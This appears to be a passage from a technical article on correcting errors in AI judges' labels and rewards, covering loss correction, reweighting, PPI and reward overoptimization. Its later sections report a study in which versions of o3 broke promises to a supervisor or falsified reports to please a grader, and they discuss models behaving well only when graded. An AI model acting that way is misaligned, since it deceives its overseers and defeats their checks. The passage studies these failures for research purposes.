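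In a comment on an earlier post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues that makes the same case, Charlie Steiner objects to the claim that people are accurate about their own values by definition. People give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it. They may even prefer the result of some other process, including an AI's. If people were always right about their values, these conflicting answers would all have to be true. Steiner accepts the weaker claim that people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to extract. But then a single answer is a fallible measurement, and a trusted label on a moral question depends on choosing which of a person's conflicting answers should count.

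Steiner also expects AI to become good enough to predict how people would respond in situations they have never faced. An AI could then predict what a human committee would say about a proposal, so the committee would not need to meet. This would greatly reduce the number of human judgements required, but people would still have to check the predictions by comparing a sample of them with what real committees decide, on questions as hard as those the AI would be used for.

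## Training on corrected labels and rewards

In the running example, a developer who trains a model on the 6,600 passes also trains it on the 1,200 that are wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many similar examples. But if the judge keeps passing the same kind of bad answer, the model learns to treat such answers as good.

### Training through the judge's error rates

*Gold loss correction*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced for classifiers, uses trusted labels to estimate the errors and then trains on the untrusted labels with those errors built in:

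1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it predicts the verdict the judge would give.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted items. Average its predicted probabilities over the truly good items, and separately over the truly bad ones. The averages form a table of error rates, which with two classes holds just the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the truth. On trusted items, compare its prediction with the trusted label. On all other items, first use the table to convert its prediction into a predicted verdict, and compare that with the verdict the judge gave.

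If the new classifier gives an answer a probability p of being good, the running example's conversion is

predicted chance of a pass = 0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p).

The correction applies the misclassification equation to one answer at a time. Suppose 40% of the answers of a certain kind are good, but the judge passes 54% of all answers of that kind. A classifier trained directly on the verdicts learns 0.54 and labels these answers good. With the correction, a pass rate of 54% corresponds to p = 0.40, so the classifier labels them bad. After training, the developer drops the conversion from p to a pass rate and uses p.

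The correction also limits how much a single wrong verdict can affect training. When the judge passes an answer, the usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the classifier's probability that the answer is good, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With the correction, the penalty can't exceed −ln(0.3), or about 1.2, because the judge passes 30% of bad answers and the predicted probability of a pass therefore never falls below 0.3.

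If the judge has already given a verdict on every trusted item, the developer can skip the first classifier and count the judge's errors directly. Otherwise, step 2 has to average the classifier's probabilities rather than count its most likely verdicts. If the classifier gives every bad answer a 30% chance of passing, its most likely verdict is always a rejection, so counting verdicts would put the judge's rate of passing bad answers at zero instead of 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that counting the most likely verdicts gave badly biased error rates.

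They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with trusted labels for 5% of the images. They corrupted the other labels at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%. When the corrupted labels were spread evenly over the categories, the average error with correction was 9.0%, compared with 31.9% without correction and 39.6% from training on the trusted labels alone. When each category's corrupted labels all moved to one other category, the average error was 6.6% with correction and 53.3% without. The second test is easier for the method because a label that is consistently wrong in a known way is nearly as informative as a correct label.

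### Weighting examples by their effect on the trusted set

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. Before each training step, it calculates whether giving each example slightly more weight would improve the model's predictions on the trusted set. This depends on the example's *gradient*, the direction in which it would move the model's parameters. An example gets a positive weight if it would move them the same way as the trusted items, and zero if it would move them the opposite way. If the judge passed a fluent but wrong answer and the trusted set contains similar answers labelled "bad", that step ignores the wrong pass. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

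Reweighting can give a wrong label no weight, but it can't reverse the label. If a judge is always wrong, reweighting has no correct labels to keep, whereas gold loss correction would learn to reverse every verdict.

In one test, Ren and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a single category and kept ten trusted images per category. Reweighting reached an accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 59.5% for ordinary training. Ordinary training followed by a short round on the same trusted images achieved much of that gain with less computation, reaching 82.8%. In another test, with evenly spread errors and 1,000 trusted images, reweighting reached 86.9% and random weights reached 86.1%, so the trusted labels contributed very little. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a regulariser, which makes it harder for the model to memorise wrong labels.

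The method needs few trusted images, though. With 15 in total, accuracy was only about two points lower than with larger sets, and adding more than 100 gave no further improvement. Further training on the trusted images, a simpler approach, matched its accuracy with around 1,000.

Hendrycks and colleagues found an average error on CIFAR-10 of 6.9% with their own method and 27.3% with reweighting. On a version with 100 categories, reweighting did worse than no correction. The label errors in these tests followed exactly the kind of fixed table that their method assumes.

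### Error rates that differ from item to item

Real judges don't follow a fixed table, as the example of a judge with lower specificity on long answers showed. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, extend loss correction to this case for the reward models that score a model's answers during training. A small network predicts separate error rates for every answer. The method then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection:

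corrected label = (label + specificity − 1) / J.

With the running example's rates, a pass becomes 1.17 and a rejection becomes −0.5. Although both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, they average to 1 over good answers and to 0 over bad ones. The untrusted labels aren't enough to determine the error rates for each answer, so the method searches for rates that make the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers.

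Pan and colleagues compared many methods on three datasets, with trusted labels for 5% of the training data. The methods included MW-Net, a 2019 successor to reweighting, and SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted labels and comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). The figures are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means that predicting the average every time would be better.

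| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gold loss correction (2018) | Yes | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| MW-Net (2019) | Yes | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| SelectiveRM (2026) | No | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef (2026) | Yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM (2026) | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The older methods clearly perform worse than newer ones, including one that uses no trusted labels. But Pan and colleagues simulated the errors and made them vary from answer to answer, in line with their method's assumptions. When they replaced the individual error rates with a single rate for all answers, CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10.

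Training against the better reward models produced safer models. Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.67 on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, after training against the uncorrected reward model. It scored 0.75 with TrainRef's reward model and 0.79 with CleanRM's.

Researchers have also applied reweighting to preference data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that training with ideal weights would produce the same model as training on clean labels, assuming unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

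### Adding the average gap to each training step

PPI can also be used in training. Each training step follows an average gradient, so the developer can compute that average from AI labels and add the average gap between the trusted and AI gradients on the calibration set. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They compute the loss from the AI judge's preferences, then subtract the average difference between the losses under the judge's and people's preferences, measured on pairs that both have compared. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports the largest gains where the AI labels differed most from people's.

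As with averages, extra AI labels can't remove the noise that comes from having few trusted labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore accept some bias. With plentiful AI labels, they apply only a share of the correction:

share = bias² / (bias² + noise²),

where the bias is that of the AI labels' gradient and the noise is the typical chance error of the fully corrected gradient. If the two are equal, the best share is one half. If the bias is three times the noise, it is 0.9. The method estimates the best share as training proceeds.

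In one experiment, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B was trained with human labels for 5% of the pairs and labels from a weaker reward model for the rest. The weaker model's labels matched human labels 74% of the time. The trained model was right on 78% of held-out pairs, compared with 71% for an unbiased correction, 68% for pooling all the labels and 66% for the human labels alone.

Part of these gains may not come from the information in the labels. In the same experiment, the method still reached 71% when the labels came from an untrained model that agreed with people only 50% of the time. This was five points above the result with human labels alone. The untrained model's labels contain no information about people's preferences, so the five points must have another source, perhaps regularisation of the kind that random weights provide.

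### Sending selected comparisons to people

Early methods for mixing human and AI preferences divided the labelling by subject. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues trained the first reward model of this kind in 2022, using human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Newer methods assign individual comparisons to humans or AI.

Labelling only the doubtful answers ruined the estimate of an average, but it can be the right choice for training data, because each trusted label replaces the judge's verdict on that answer. The judge in the running example marked 2,000 answers as doubtful, and its verdicts on 1,200 of them were wrong. If experts label all 2,000, the share of correct labels in the training data rises from 82% to 94%. Labelling 2,000 random answers would raise it only to about 86%.

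*RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on AI preferences, uses its scores to find the comparisons that the AI probably got wrong, sends those to people to label, and repeats. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences, GPT-4o's labels were right 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the comparisons, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy. On summaries of online posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Replacing 6% of the labels can directly correct at most 6%, so most of the 15-point gain must come from what the reward model learned from the corrections. With the same number of human labels, the method also did better on a half or a quarter of the data than on all of it.

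Another approach predicts which mixture will work before buying the labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how good a reward model each candidate mixture would produce and picks the best mixture. They tested the reward models, and answers selected with them, but not models trained on the mixtures with DPO or reinforcement learning. *Who Should We Listen to More?* also tests models trained with DPO. It chooses comparisons by how well the result would serve people with different preferences, since a mixture can raise average accuracy while misrepresenting a minority.

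### Weak teachers and easy problems

Some researchers have tried training models without trusted labels on the hard cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that produced the labels, and on language tasks a training method that encouraged confident predictions brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. The gains were much smaller for predicting people's preferences. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them, with some success, to choose answers to harder ones.

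An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues helps to explain how a model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They labelled CIFAR-10 by drawing labels at random from a weak classifier's probabilities, which they had deliberately flattened. Only 40% of the labels were right, but a network trained on them without correction was right 72% of the time, because many of the mistakes were random and cancelled out. This left little systematic error to remove, so gold loss correction with 1% trusted labels raised accuracy by only about one point. With 10% trusted labels, it raised accuracy from 74% to 81%.

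A weak teacher's systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so follow-up work adds trusted labels to measure them. Frankel and colleagues used this method to train a reward model that became more accurate than its teacher, which was 74% accurate. For mathematics, developers now often check the final answer automatically instead of using a learned reward.

### Fine-tuning the judge

A developer can use trusted labels to train a judge instead of correcting the judge's labels. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how to allocate about 50,000 labels when training a judge that compares two answers and states the probability that people would prefer the second.

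In one version, 5,000 comparisons had ten labels each, and supervised fine-tuning taught the judge to write the share of labels that favoured the second answer. In the other, 50,000 comparisons had one label each, and the judge learned by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (stated probability − label)²,

where the label is 1 if the second answer won and 0 otherwise. This reward makes honesty the best policy even though no single label shows the true probability. If 70% of people prefer the second answer, a judge that states 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 1 earns 0.70.

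Training on the many single labels gave better results. On new comparisons, Gemma 2 9B agreed with the majority 87.1% of the time after reinforcement learning and 83.1% after supervised fine-tuning. On PandaLM, where three people labelled each comparison, the reinforcement-learning version agreed with the human majority 73.17% of the time, compared with 66.47% for GPT-4. On JudgeBench, which has objectively right answers in areas such as reasoning and coding, it scored 46.57%, between Gemini 1.5 Pro (44.57%) and GPT-4o (50.86%).

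Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater variety of comparisons. That is plausible, but they changed the training method and the arrangement of labels at the same time, so either could be responsible. The advantage also nearly vanished on PandaLM when the supervised version learned to write out its reasoning first, which brought it to 72.47%. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the study shows how to imitate that model efficiently. Human labels may be noisier in ways that make repeated labels more valuable.

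A developer who only needs better probabilities may not need fine-tuning. Temperature scaling gave Gemma a slightly lower calibration error (0.083) than reinforcement learning did (0.088), although scaling left the verdicts unchanged. With either method, the developer has to measure the judge's errors on separate labels.

### Why a calibrated reward goes wrong during training

Suppose the developer now rewards a model for every answer that the judge passes. Before training, 3% of the model's answers falsely report that it has checked its result. The judge passes all of these, but only 20% are correct. It passes 65% of the other answers, so training favours the false reports. Suppose they grow to half of all answers, while the rest stay as good as before:

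| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of a check | 3% | 50% |
| Raw score | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Score from the old verdict-to-probability mapping | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The mapping was correct when the developer fitted it, but training then shifted passes towards answers that the judge overrates. Other corrections based on the old labels also fail, with PPI giving 0.76 and Rogan–Gladen 0.87. The developer would have had little chance of predicting this, because a calibration set of 200 answers would contain only about six false reports.

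Using scores to choose among answers from an unchanged model is less dangerous than training the model on them. If a score is calibrated for a given question, the best-scoring of several answers is as likely to be good as its score implies. But the best of 100 answers comes from roughly the top 1% of scores, and a calibration set of 200 has only about two labels in that range.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for people and supplied the labels for training smaller reward models, which then guided the choice of answers. As the selection became stricter, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

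gain = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training labels made the decline less severe.

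A model can exploit a grader in a more general way if it works out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

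| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents had taught it about the grader. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could falsify a report, and in harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets.

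The finding matters for calibration because the judge's errors may now depend on the circumstances in which the model answered. Experts who labelled the late version's work in the honesty condition would find few broken promises. Their labels would be accurate but would not help predict what the same model does when it expects a different grader.

### Fresh trusted labels on the current model's outputs

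Fresh labels fix this, as they do other kinds of drift. In the example above, labelling 200 random answers from the trained model would give an average gap of −0.42 instead of −0.06, and PPI would return the true accuracy of 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.04.

Frankel and colleagues build this into training. Their version for reinforcement learning draws eight new answers to each question at every step. An AI reward model scores all of them, and a trusted source also scores the answers to a small share of the questions. The method estimates the reward model's current bias from the difference between the two sets of scores, and uses that estimate to set the strength of the correction. On school mathematics, the trained model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training questions had trusted scores, and 75.2% when 30% did. Models trained with an unbiased correction scored 1.5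 to 2 points lower.

The trusted scores in this test came from an automatic check of the final answer, so they took almost no work to produce. With human experts, the same design would require 40,000 labels over 500 steps, assuming ten labelled questions per step and eight answers per question. At five minutes per label, that is more than 3,000 hours of work.

Labelling in rounds takes less work, but ten rounds of 200 labels would still take one person about a year at the pace of the GDPval experts. Each round's estimate is also imprecise. With the running example's judge, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about four points, so a five-point fall in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. The developer can keep each round's labels useful for longer by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a standard part of reinforcement learning from preferences,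 but the model then improves more slowly.

Xia and colleagues propose reusing old human labels by weighting each labelled pair by how much more likely the new model is than the old one to produce those two answers. If each answer has become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times. In the example, the six or so labelled false reports would each count about 17 times, and their errors would dominate the result. Even with perfect weights, the standard error would be about 0.08, so the 200 old labels would be less informative than 50 fresh ones. If the old sample contained no false reports, weighting could not reveal the problem.

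Fresh labels also need to come from work the model does under ordinary conditions, with no sign that anyone will grade it. Otherwise a model like the late version of o3 could behave well on just the answers the experts see. And if the experts' labels become part of the reward, training will start to favour answers that exploit the experts' mistakes.
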